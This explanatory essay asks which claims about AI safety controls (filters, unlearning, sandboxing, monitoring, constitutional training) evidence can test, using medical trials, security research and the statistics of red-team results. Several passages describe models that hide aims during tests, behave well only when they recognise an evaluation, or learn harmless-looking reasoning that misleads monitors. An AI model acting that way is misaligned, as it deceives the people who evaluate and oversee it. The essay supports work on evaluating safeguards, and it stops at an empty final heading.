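# Which AI Safety Controls Can Be Shown to Work

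## What is a safety control, and what does it mean for one to work?

A safety control is any measure a developer takes to stop an AI system from causing harm, or to stop people from using it to cause harm. Controls matter most for the strongest general-purpose models, which power chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). Many of the companies that build these models have adopted an if-then rule. If tests show that a model could give a novice real help with, for example, a biological weapon, the company will release it only with stronger controls. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the research, several companies applied such controls as a precaution in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model could give this kind of help. The decision to release such a model therefore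 depends on the controls working, but the same review found only limited evidence on how well they work across the real uses of these systems.

### Five kinds of control

Refusal training and filters are meant to keep a user from getting dangerous help. In refusal training, developers train a model on examples of harmful requests, including deliberately tricky ones, until it declines them. A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it and blocks harmful material.

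Unlearning is further training that suppresses a particular body of knowledge in a finished model, such as knowledge of biological hazards. A model with refusal training alone still has the knowledge. If unlearning succeeds, even someone who gets past the refusals or obtains a copy of the model should be unable to extract it.

Sandboxing restricts what an agent can access. A developer might let the agent write and run code but not post to the internet or change files outside one folder. The aim is to limit the damage the agent can do, whatever it attempts and for whatever reason.

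With monitoring, a developer watches the system in use. Some monitors search users' conversations for signs of a malicious project, so the developer can close the account. Others search the model's chain of thought (the working notes it produces before an answer) for signs of deception or a harmful plan. Monitoring is supposed to catch what the other controls miss, early enough for someone to intervene.

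To train a model on a written constitution, the developer first writes a document describing how the model should behave. AI systems then grade the model's answers against the document, and the grades guide its training. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment as methods of this kind. The training is meant to keep the model from choosing harmful actions on its own, including in situations that no written rule covers.

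Other lists group controls differently. The Forum puts refusal training and constitutional training under one heading, since both shape the model's behaviour, and puts sandboxing next to identity checks on users. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, counts pre-deployment evaluations as a safeguard, along with filtering of training data, later training, monitoring and access control. But an evaluation doesn't stop harm by itself, so it is better treated as evidence about the other measures. Companies usually use several controls together because they expect one to catch what another misses.

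### Activity, performance and outcome

A company that calls a control effective may mean one of three things. It may mean activity, for example that the filter ran on every request or that the company banned thousands of accounts. It may mean performance, for example that the filter blocked 99% of the harmful requests in a test. Or it may mean outcome, that is, less harm happened in the world than would have without the control. The table gives an example of each for the five kinds of control, with invented figures.

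| Control | Activity | Performance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and filters | The filter checked every request | It blocked 99% of harmful test requests | Fewer people did harm with the model's help |
| Unlearning | The developer ran the unlearning procedure | The model does no better than guesswork on questions about the subject | Nobody recovered the knowledge and used it |
| Sandboxing | The agent ran only inside the sandbox | The agent failed to get out in 500 trials | Agents did less damage to outside systems |
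| Monitoring | The company closed 10,000 accounts | The monitor flagged 95% of planted cases | Fewer malicious projects succeeded |
| Constitution | The developer trained the model on the document | The model's answers fit the document in 98% of test dilemmas | The model did less harm when it acted on its own |

A control's activity, such as the number of accounts a company bans, is the easiest measure to count but also the hardest to interpret. If a company bans twice as many accounts this year as last, misuse may have doubled, detection may have improved, or the company may have started banning people for lesser violations. The count also leaves out everyone whose misuse the monitor missed.

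Performance figures are more informative, but even a high figure doesn't show that a control prevents harm. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Even if the filter stops every attempt, the harm is unchanged if the person gets the same help from another company's model. A strict control can also hinder people who do protective work. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* notes that bans on suspicious users can impede useful safety research.

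Computer security has an official scheme of this kind. NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024), from the US standards agency, sorts measures into implementation, effectiveness, efficiency and impact. Implementation measures, such as the share of servers with the standard configuration, are close to measures of activity. Efficiency measures concern speed. Effectiveness measures cover both how well controls are working and whether they achieve the desired result, so they combine performance and outcome. Impact measures mostly cover effects on the organisation itself, such as money saved, fines and public trust. That is reasonable for a firm guarding its own network, because the firm bears the losses from a break-in and can add them up. But the controls on an AI model mostly protect people outside the company that developed it, and their losses don't appear in its accounts.

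The AI industry's terminology also blurs the distinction between a control's outcomes and its performance in tests. The Frontier Model Forum defines a "mitigation effectiveness assessment" as verifying that a measure achieves its intended reduction in risk, which is an outcome. But the methods it lists include internal safety teams, outside testers and rewards for people who report flaws, and all three examine how the control performs when someone tests it.

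### The heart drugs that worked

In one well-documented medical case, drugs performed excellently but the outcome was a disaster. People who have had a heart attack often have extra, badly timed heartbeats, which are associated with a higher risk of sudden death. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed several drugs that suppressed the extra beats, believing this would reduce deaths.

Nobody had shown that. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the story from research by Bennett Holman. The US drug regulator and the manufacturers held a conference to decide whether approval trials should count deaths or only extra heartbeats. They settled on heartbeats, which were cheaper to count. The regulator accepted this even though several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing the extra beats did not guarantee any benefit to the patient. Extra beats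 became a surrogate endpoint, the medical term for a measurable stand-in for the result that people care about.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began enrolling patients in 1987 to test the belief directly. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary by the trial's sponsor, doctors first gave the drugs to every eligible patient. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to continue on a drug or receive a placebo. By the end of March 1989, the doctors had recruited 2,309 people, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75%. The drugs had therefore already suppressed extra beats in every patient the trial compared, including those who then received the placebo.

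The investigators stopped the main part of the trial early. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, against 22 of 725 on placebo, a risk 2.5 times as high. Thirty-three patients on the drugs and 9 on placebo had died from an irregular heartbeat or had a non-fatal cardiac arrest, the events the drugs were supposed to prevent. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but later stopped that part too because of excess deaths.

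The measurements of performance were correct, but the inference from them failed. It depended on the assumptions that suppressing the beats would remove the danger and that the drugs would not make death more likely in some other way. Other treatments have gone wrong in the same way. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes how fluoride, used to treat brittle bones, raised bone density while fractures increased. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to AI the medical rule that a proxy supports a claim about the real endpoint only if it predicts that endpoint in the population concerned.

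An AI control could fail as the heart drugs did. Suppose a developer trains a model until its chain of thought no longer sets off the monitor. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. The number of alarms would fall, as the number of extra heartbeats did, but the danger might have grown.

However, it would be a mistake to generalize too far from CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, criticizes doctors for applying its result, which came from heart-attack survivors, to many other heart patients whom the trial never studied. For AI, CAST shows that good performance can accompany a bad outcome, but not how often this happens. AI safety controls are also harder to test than the drugs in CAST, whose investigators had a placebo group and could count deaths. To run the same trial on a filter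 that guards against biological weapons, a company would have to switch it off for half its users and wait for attacks. Nobody would permit this, and attacks would be too rare to compare the two groups anyway.

### Threat model, safety case and likelihood ratio

Because outcomes are hard to count, people who argue that a control works have to infer outcomes from its performance. Three terms for parts of this inference are common in the field.

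A threat model describes who might cause the harm, what skill and resources they have, and what route they would take. One threat model might describe a person without laboratory training who asks a chatbot for help over several weeks. Another might describe a government team that steals the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) and runs the model on its own machines. A filter that blocks 99% of test requests may seriously hinder the untrained person, but it would not hinder the government team, because the filter is a separate program and the team would run the model without it. A performance figure therefore can't show how much harm a control prevents unless the threat model is also specified.

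A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six UK industries use them and adapts the method to AI. The developer first describes the whole system and the setting in which it will run. The developer then breaks the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" into concrete ones, such as that the weights will not leave the server. Next, the developer states assumptions about the setting, for example that customers will keep to the terms of service. Finally, the developer argues, for each part of the system and then for the parts together, that the probability of each unacceptable outcome is below a threshold, such as 0.1% over the period of use.

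Different kinds of control support different parts of such an argument. Clymer and colleagues distinguish arguments that a system is unable to do the harm, that outside measures would prevent it, and that the system would not do it even if it could. A fourth type relies on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers. Unlearning would support an argument from inability. Filters, sandboxes and monitors are outside measures, while refusal training and a constitution bear on what the system would do. Citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Clymer and colleagues warn that the writers of a safety case often leave out an important threat and that its assessors may not notice. They recommend that independent experts write an opposing "risk case" for the regulator to consider alongside the safety case.

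A likelihood ratio measures how much a single piece of evidence in such an argument is worth. It is the probability of a result if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the system is safe:

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{safe})}$$

A ratio of 1 is no evidence, because the result was equally likely either way. A ratio far below 1 is strong evidence of safety, and a ratio far above 1 is strong evidence of danger. In an example from Kaur, an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model does so for one in 2,000. If a test of 520 prompts produces no harmful answers, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the test should then lower their estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 44%.

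### Why the claim is the thing to classify

The same evidence about a control can support one claim and leave another open, so the controls themselves can't be sorted into those that can be shown to work and those that can't. In the case of the heart drugs, Leefmann describes the studies that counted extra beats as adequate for finding out whether the drugs suppressed the beats, but inadequate for finding out whether they helped the patient.

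Measurement theory has a more general version of this point. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of how researchers reason from AI test scores, treats validity as a property of the interpretation someone puts on a score, rather than of the test itself. On this view, a score that is valid grounds for a modest conclusion can be poor grounds for an ambitious one. The more general the conclusion, the more conditions have to hold and the more evidence it needs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes a similar approach. It first specifies the property in question and the exact claim about it, then examines whether a given test measures that property and covers all of it.

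Suppose a company uses a filter to screen a chatbot's answers on biology. The company can check its logs to see whether the filter ran on every request last month. It can test whether the filter flags 99% of the requests that experts have labelled dangerous by comparing the filter's decisions with those labels. The claim that a skilled attacker would need more than a week to get past the filter is harder to test, because real attackers won't take part and the company must hire people to play them. If the company claims that the filter has prevented an attack, it is difficult to name any observation that would prove the claim wrong.

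## Which claims about a control can evidence bear on?

In computer security, claims that a defence has prevented attacks have the same problem. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) traces it to the way people justify security measures. Most of the paper's examples involve passwords, but its argument applies to any measure against a harm that may or may not occur.

### Why nobody can observe safety

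When people call a system secure, they mean that it will hold up in the future, not only that it has held up so far. A failure shows that a system was insecure, but no amount of trouble-free use shows that it is secure, because the failure may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That didn't show that the password was secure or refute the prediction that a thief would one day guess it.

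This matters for two claims that people often make about a control. One is that the control is sufficient, meaning that every system with it is safe. The other is that the control is necessary, meaning that every system without it is unsafe. Let $X$ be the set of systems that have the control and $Y$ the set of systems that will never suffer the harm. Then the claims are:

$$\text{sufficient: } X \subseteq Y \qquad\qquad \text{necessary: } Y \subseteq X$$

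A single successful attack that harms a system with the control refutes the claim that the control is sufficient for safety. Refuting the claim that the control is necessary would take a system that lacks it and is safe. No observation can show that a system is safe, meaning that it belongs to $Y$, so no observation can refute a claim of necessity.

A claim that a control is sufficient can be refuted even after a mathematical proof supports it. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes how researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, protected confidential information. They wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. But the proof did not cover timing, and four years later the Spectre attack showed that an attacker could infer secrets from small differences in how long a processor took to run a program.

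If even one person gets past an AI model's filter and does harm, that disproves the claim "a model with this filter is safe." But no evidence could disprove the claim "a model without this filter is unsafe," because even if a company runs an unfiltered model for three years and nothing happens, a defender of filters can reply that the attack is still to come.

If a standards body defined a safe model as one that has a filter, every unfiltered model would be unsafe by definition, but this wouldn't show whether filtered models do less harm. Weakening the claim from "an unfiltered model will give harmful help" to "an unfiltered model can give harmful help" doesn't solve the problem. If "can" means that no filter stops the model, the weaker claim would only mean that the model has no filter.

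### Measures go in and rarely come out

Herley worried mainly about how this affects defenders over time. Each new attack refutes the claim that the existing measures are enough, which is a reason to add another. But if people adopted a measure because "nobody is safe without it", no later evidence can count against keeping it. Mistaken measures therefore stay in place, and the list of measures keeps growing, along with any rules based on it.

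The list can become impossible to follow. Standard advice is to choose a strong, different password for every account. Herley cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to memorising pi to 1,362 places. The defender can't identify the least useful items and drop them, because nobody has measured their effects. Herley also cites a survey of 231 security experts, who differed widely on which advice mattered most.

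One password rule was dropped, however. Many organisations used to make people change their passwords on a schedule. The 2025 edition of NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, a US government guideline, forbids this, and the previous edition had already advised against it. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, describe an experiment in which researchers could easily guess many people's new passwords from their old ones. No experiment could show that people are secure without regular changes, but this one refuted a narrower belief that the practice depended on, that a new password keeps out a thief who has the old one.

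Evidence can count against a control if its defenders have said how it is supposed to work. If a developer justifies a filter only by saying that release without it would be irresponsible, critics have no claim about how it works to test.

### How to make a claim testable

Herley's first formal claim is that a prediction that something will happen is unfalsifiable "unless an interval is specified". For example, the prediction that someone will misuse an unfiltered model can be proved wrong only if it includes a deadline, such as the end of next year.

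A deadline is seldom enough. Herley's general remedy is to state the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For an AI control, these include the period, the population and the adversary. Suppose a developer says that customers need its sandbox. A testable version of the claim is that coding agents doing ordinary work for the company's 50 largest customers will damage at least one outside system within six months if they run without the sandbox. If they run without it for six months and cause no such damage, the developer was wrong.

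Vague conditions bring the problem back. If a claim concerns "a sufficiently motivated attacker", its defender can explain away every failed attack by saying the attacker wasn't motivated enough. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley recommends trying to describe the evidence that would convince you that you are wrong, and he sees a real problem with the policy if you can't.

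A precise claim covers fewer situations. Six months without an incident among 50 customers do not show what happens when someone deliberately misleads the agents. Böhme argues that nobody can claim a security mechanism is effective in general and permanently, however well it does on a benchmark. He recommends that defenders keep looking for counterexamples and repair the mechanism after each one.

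### Claims that a control merely helps

Companies often claim only that a control improves safety. Herley thinks evidence usually can't refute this claim either. A study can support it by finding that people with the control suffer less harm than people without it. But if both groups suffer the same amount of harm, the control may still improve safety. It may be a backup, like lifeboats, which matter only if the ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for the moment. Or the harm may be too rare for the study to detect a difference. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to observe millions of users for several years.

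A randomised trial can overcome some of these difficulties. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of training against phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to get passwords or install harmful software. UC San Diego Health randomly divided more than 19,500 employees into five groups and sent them fake phishing emails over eight months. Anyone who clicked the link saw training material in four of the groups and an error page in the fifth, the control group.

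The training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of email mattered far more: 1 or 2% of recipients fell for some emails, and 30% fell for others. Without a control group, a switch to less convincing emails could have been mistaken for an effect of the training. Ho and colleagues concluded that such training, as organisations currently run it, is unlikely to be worth its considerable cost.

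The trial worked because the hospital sent the attacks itself, so the researchers didn't have to wait for a rare event and the attacker couldn't switch to another route. They measured clicks on fake emails, not break-ins. The trial refuted the claim that training greatly reduces such clicks, but whether the result extends to break-ins depends on how well the fake emails represent real ones. Herley's objection therefore holds against claims of improvement whose defenders don't say what result would count against them. He accepts that a claim of better outcomes under stated conditions can be refuted.

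Where real attacks are common, researchers can use those instead. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviewed 18 studies that compare firms' defences with the incidents they suffered. Exposing less of the firm's network to attack and installing security updates quickly consistently ranked highest. But nobody had assigned these defences at random, so the comparisons can mislead. Firms that required a second proof of identity at login were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack (69% paid, against 81% of other firms), although a login check has no obvious bearing on recovery from one. The review suggests that these firms may have had better security in general. It also found that this login check cut the risk of a break-in by 99% in a study of individual Microsoft accounts. In a study of firms' insurance claims, the same check ranked last of eleven measures, possibly because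 the firms faced more skilled attackers.

Researchers have no comparable set of AI-assisted biological attacks to study, so they study the steps that might lead to one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with or without access to AI models. Access did not improve the completion rate for the main sequence of tasks, but so few people in either group completed it that the result is weak evidence. Herley saw rare events as a difficulty for studies of real attacks too.

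### When passing a test counts

A control can pass a test that a defective control would also pass. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, wanted theories to survive severe tests. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, made this idea more exact. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Passing a test therefore counts in a control's favour only if the control would probably have failed had it been defective.

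If a developer tests a filter on the same 1,000 requests used to train it, a good filter will pass, but so will one that has only memorised the requests. To find out whether a test is severe, meaning that a faulty filter would probably fail it, the developer can run it on a reference case, which is a model or input known to have the fault. If a deliberately weakened filter also passes, the test is not severe enough to be useful.

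Kaur gives a way to quantify how much a failed attack tells us about a model's safety. If a team of attackers breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a new model has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which is substantial evidence of safety from one attempt. If the team instead breaks 90% of both, the ratio is 1 and its failure is no evidence, even though its success rate against unsafe models is just as high.

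Mayo herself doesn't accept the likelihood ratio as a full measure of evidence. Many Bayesians, who treat evidence as a reason to revise probabilities, hold that the ratio captures all the evidence in the observed data. Mayo objects that a claim can get a high ratio merely because its rival is bad. A single white swan overwhelmingly favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it does almost nothing to establish the figure of 90%. She also objects that the ratio doesn't reflect how the researchers got the result, for example whether they ran many tests and picked the best.

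Both objections matter for AI. In Kaur's benchmark example, an unsafe model misbehaves at one fixed rate and an acceptable model at a lower one. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test fits neither description. A tester can keep the ratio and meet much of Mayo's objection by counting such models as unsafe and disclosing every test, including the ones that went badly. But the tester then needs some idea of how likely such a model is to pass, which may be unknown.

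### Four questions to ask of a claim

A reader can sort most claims about a control with four questions.

| Question | Why it matters | A claim it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone know the right answers? | Without them, nobody can mark the results | "The monitor flags every deceptive answer" |
| Is the adversary available? | If not, someone has to stand in | "Criminals can't get the model to help them" |
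| Does the tested system react to the test? | If so, it may behave differently in use | "The model has no hidden aim" |
| Is there a comparison without the control? | If not, the result may have another cause | "The filter reduced misuse" |

A claim about a control is observable if it covers only the cases tested and the testers know the right answers to those cases. Anyone who has the cases and the answers can check it.

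To test a claim about real attackers, testers have to use a red-team proxy, which can be hired people or automated attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the results of such tests can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they have and which tools the model can use. The team may also miss important kinds of risk. A proxy is therefore better at refuting a claim than at supporting it. If one hired novice gets past a filter, that shows a novice can do it, but if they all fail, the result supports the claim only to the extent that they resemble the people the developer is worried about.

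If nobody can describe an observation that would contradict the claim, it is an unfalsifiable claim.

The question about comparison matters even when the other answers are good. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested biology assistants that added a control to a model whose provider already blocked some requests. Two of these combinations seemed good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When the study separated the layers, the provider's blocking accounted for 55.3 points of the measured effect, and the two added controls for −4.3 and 0.0. Someone who tested only the combination could have credited the wrong control. Similarly, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that red-team reports rarely measure what their participants could have done with an ordinary web search.

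### Three reasons a claim may seem untestable

Some claims are unfalsifiable only because they are worded vaguely. For example, "Users are safer with this filter" becomes testable once someone specifies the users, the harm, the period and a comparison group.

Other claims can't be verified by behaviour alone. Suppose a developer claims that a model has no hidden aim. If the model reveals one, the claim is false. But *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model that hides its aim during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a version of this under stated assumptions about what the model can do and what the tester can see. If a model can respond to signs that it is being tested, good behaviour in a finite set of tests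 can't identify its underlying aims. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. It behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

Evidence from inside the model might settle such a claim. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. The researchers could calculate those rates because they knew which answers were deceptive. It is harder to say how well the detectors would catch an aim that nobody knew about. Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods are mature enough yet to close the gap on their own.

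Finally, a claim may simply be too expensive to test. Kaur calculates that if an unsafe model does harm in fewer than about 14 of every million trials, and an acceptable model does so half as often, even 100,000 trials without harm would not halve the odds that the model being tested is unsafe. A bigger budget or a more discriminating test could make such a claim practical to check without any change to its wording.

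### One filter, three claims

Suppose a company has a filter for questions about biological weapons and makes three claims about it.

"This filter blocks 99% of these 1,000 dangerous requests" is an observable claim. Once experts have labelled the requests as dangerous, the company can check the claim by counting how many the filter blocks. If it blocks only 980, the claim is false. The test should also include harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would score 100% on the dangerous ones. Outsiders may still be unable to check such a claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) considers a similar one, that constitutional training makes a model refuse 99% of attempts to trick it. To evaluate that, an outsider needs the attempts, the constitution, the grading rules and the exact version of the model. Typically the developer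 withholds the attempts and gives no grading rules.

To test the claim "A novice with 100 hours cannot get past it", the company needs a red team to stand in for real attackers. It can hire people without biology training for 100 hours and have experts judge what they obtain. One success refutes the claim. If all the novices fail, the company still has to argue that real attackers wouldn't be more persistent or better at asking.

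*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest biology tasks. Despite the models' controls, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses. That is a bad sign for the controls, but it rests on the participants' own reports, and such information is not the same as help with a weapon. Novices with AI models were also 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This comparison measures how much the models helped. Measuring how much the controls reduced that help would have required another group using the same models without controls.

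A company's claim that its filter has prevented attacks is unfalsifiable as worded, because the company can credit the filter if no attack has occurred and say there would otherwise have been more if one has. A log of blocked requests doesn't show that the filter prevented an attack, since the people who sent them may have been students, been incapable of an attack, or got the same help elsewhere. The company could instead predict that fewer novices will produce a workable attack plan within 100 hours using the filtered model than using an unfiltered one, and test this by randomly assigning 200 hired novices to the two models. Such a trial could prove the prediction wrong, although the prediction is about hired novices and written plans rather than attacks.

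## How much does a clean record prove?

Safety testers often send a model several hundred dangerous requests and get no harmful answers. A clean result is a test or period of use in which nobody saw a failure. Even a model that fails occasionally will often produce a clean result. How much that result proves depends mostly on the number of independent trials and how rare the failure is.

### The rule of three

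Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of dangerous requests, and each request is an independent trial. The model gets through one request without failing with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. By convention, testers reject any failure rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject satisfies:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

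Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. The 95% describes the reliability of the method. If the true rate were above that bound, 300 trials would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

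AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a clean result on all of them puts an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. At that rate, a model would still give 5,700 harmful answers per million such requests.

### What passing says about an unsafe model

The rule of three gives the worst failure rate that a clean result leaves open. The likelihood ratio shows how far that result should change someone's mind. If an unsafe model fails at rate $p_u$ and a safe one at the lower rate $p_s$, the ratio for a clean result is:

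$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

In the first section's example, an unsafe model that fails once in 1,000 prompts passes the 520-prompt test 59% of the time, and a safe model that fails once in 2,000 passes it 77% of the time. Dividing 59% by 77% gives the ratio of 0.77. A pass is weak evidence that a model is safe, because most such unsafe models would also pass.

If failures are ten times as common, the same test is much more useful. A model that fails once in 100 prompts passes all 520 only 0.5% of the time, compared with 7% for a model that fails once in 200. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.07, so a clean result cuts the odds that the model is unsafe about fourteenfold.

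At these higher rates, even one failure in 520 prompts favours the safer model, with a ratio of 0.15, because the safer model would fail 2.6 times on average and the unsafe one 5.2 times. At the lower rates, one failure favours the unsafe model, with a ratio of 1.54. These comparisons concern only how often a model fails. One reproducible failure would be enough to show that a model can produce a particular dangerous answer.

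### Rare failures need enormous tests

To cut the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of $K$, a tester needs roughly this many clean prompts:

$$n \approx \frac{\ln K}{p_u - p_s}$$

When failures are rarer, the difference between the two rates is smaller, so the test needs to be larger. The table gives Kaur's figures for a safe model that fails half as often as the unsafe one.

| The unsafe model fails once in | Prompts for it to pass less than 5% of the time | Clean prompts to halve the odds | Clean prompts to cut the odds tenfold | Clean prompts to cut the odds a hundredfold |
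|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How large $K$ should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. If the regulator starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, it should require a hundredfold reduction in those odds.

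Kaur reviewed eight test sets of 250 to 2,100 questions each. Seven were large enough to give a 95% chance of catching a model that fails once in 100 prompts. None was large enough to give the same chance of catching one that fails once in 1,000.

Showing that a new control has improved a model takes even more prompts, because the developer has to measure both versions. If the control cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

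The formula can also be used in reverse, to get a failure rate from a number of prompts. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that anyone could feasibly run, which gives the previous section's limit of 14 failures in a million for halving the odds. To reduce the odds a hundredfold, the limit is about 92 in a million. Nobody knows whether models help with biological weapons at rates below these limits, and Kaur doesn't claim that they do.

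The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption about budgets, and a developer that can run ten million can detect failures a hundred times as rare. A smaller test can also be informative if testers count partial help as a failure, as well as complete instructions, because they will see more failures. But to draw conclusions about complete instructions from that test, someone has to argue that models that give partial help more often also give complete instructions more often.

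### Why attack success rate misleads

Researchers usually summarise a red-team test by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the testers got the model to do something it should refuse. This figure depends on the testers as well as the model. If it falls from 20% to 2% between two versions of a model, the new version may be harder to attack, or its testers may have been less skilled.

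As the previous section showed, a team's failure to break a model is evidence that the model is safe only if the team breaks unsafe models more often than safe ones. If the difference is small, each failure is weak evidence. Kaur considers a team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. If this team fails in five independent campaigns against a new model, the likelihood ratio is $(0.10/0.15)^5$, or 0.13. One failed campaign by a team that breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones is slightly stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.11.

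A campaign by that better team provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list, if the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the safe model fails half as often. The comparison shows why a developer with a limited budget might gain more by improving its testers than by adding prompts. Kaur chose the teams' success rates as illustrations, though, so they aren't evidence that real red teams are this good.

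Testers can easily overstate how many trials they ran. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the one before, has run one trial. To run a second independent trial, the developer has to start again with another expert who hasn't seen the first one's results.

To measure a team's success rates, a developer needs reference models. It can deliberately make several models unsafe and ask the team to attack them, without telling the team which ones they are. It also needs some acceptable models, to find out how often the team reports a failure in those. These are harder to obtain, because someone first has to establish that they are acceptable. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build unsafe reference models, but almost none publish how often their testers succeed against them.

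A handful of reference models gives only a rough estimate of how well a team can detect unsafe ones. Suppose a team breaks all ten of the unsafe models it attacks. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, it could still be missing up to 26% of such models. If it also breaks 10% of acceptable models, the likelihood ratio for a failed attack on a new model could be as weak as 0.26/0.90, or 0.29. The reference models must also have the kind of fault that worries the developer. If their faults are easy to find, or if the new model can recognise a test and they can't, the team will look more capable than it is.

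### Prompts that resemble each other

The arithmetic so far assumes that every prompt is an independent trial. In practice, the writers of a benchmark often produce many versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the average number of prompts in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. If all prompts in a family always gave the same result, the test would be equivalent to only 21 independent trials.

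Sampling several answers to the same prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur examines a result Anthropic published for its model Claude 2. Testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, and Anthropic reported that on four prompts the model gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But a user's chance of receiving a harmful answer depends on the share of answers that are harmful, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were, so the number could have been four or nearly twenty.

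### Prompts unlike real use

A clean result bounds the failure rate only for the kind of request the testers sent. If every prompt is about chemistry, the result gives no bound for biology, no matter how many prompts there are.

Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Clean results on these benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use. They may be a better guide to deliberate misuse, since the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks.

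### Three years without a catastrophe

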